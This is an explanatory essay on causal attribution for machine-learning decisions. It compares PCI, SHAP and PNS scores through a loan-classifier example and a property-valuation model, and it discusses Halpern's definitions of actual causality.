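The largest application is a property-valuation model in commercial use, with components trained on millions of data points. SHAP assigned nearly all the responsibility to a few variables close to the final valuation, whereas PCI spread it over variables further upstream. The researchers withheld the variables' names under a confidentiality agreement. Nobody knows the correct attributions, and the researchers present the application as evidence that PCI can run on such a model, not that its scores are right.

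### A classifier has to have a step to skip

The remedy requires a model that represents the intermediate step. Querying a classifier does not by itself provide such a model, because different programs can give the same answers through different steps.

Take the loan classifier, A and (B or C), and an applicant with a low income, no savings and no guarantor. At least three programs could implement the rule:

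- One tests income first and refuses her without looking at the rest of her form. If we hold the fact that she did not fail the second test and raise her income, she gets the loan. Her low income is the actual cause of the refusal.
- Another looks for savings or a guarantor first and refuses her without looking at her income. By the same reasoning, her lack of savings is an actual cause, and so is her lack of a guarantor, but her low income is not.
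- A third gives two points for a high income and one each for savings and a guarantor, and requires three. It skips nothing. The actual causes are two pairs, low income with no savings and low income with no guarantor.

All three programs make the same decision on each of the eight possible applications, so querying them cannot show which feature the lender's program ignored. PN, PS and PNS are also the same for all three. This is a limitation if the applicant wants to know how the program reached its decision, but an advantage if she wants to know which decisions it would make. Urbaniak and colleagues accept that applying PCI to a black-box predictor means giving up the sensitivity to causal paths that motivates it.

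An investigator with the source code, or with a log of which checks the bank ran, can represent the missing step.

### Responsibility and the next application

The objection also relies on an intuition about who or what is responsible. This intuition has some independent support, since Alice's credit did not influence the decision on an account that traces how the outcome came about. But intuitions about such cases have not led to a settled definition of causality. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) found that a definition he had earlier developed with Pearl conflicted with most people's judgements in some cases. He concluded that structural equations alone do not determine what caused what, and added assumptions about what normally happens. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* compares three versions of the definition and concedes that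 there is no convincing way to prove one of them right, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

Urbaniak and colleagues judge the scores for Alice and Bob by seven requirements of their own, and PCI meets all seven. One is that Bob's gender bears some responsibility for the refusal of his loan, because being a man led to the check that he failed. PNS gives his gender a score of 0, which they count as a failure. A woman with Bob's credit would have had no chance of a loan, so being a man could only have helped him. Someone who defines responsibility as making the refusal more likely would consider 0 correct.

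A regulator investigating discrimination has good reason to prefer Halpern's answer about Alice. Urbaniak and colleagues argue that explanations should not leave out gender merely because an applicant cannot change it, since doing so could hide a fault in the bank's policy. Alice may find PNS more useful if she plans to apply again. Improving her credit would raise her chance of a loan from 0 to 18%, which is the PNS of 0.18. The 0.71 for changing her gender while holding the check result fixed does not help her, because it describes an applicant the bank could never have.
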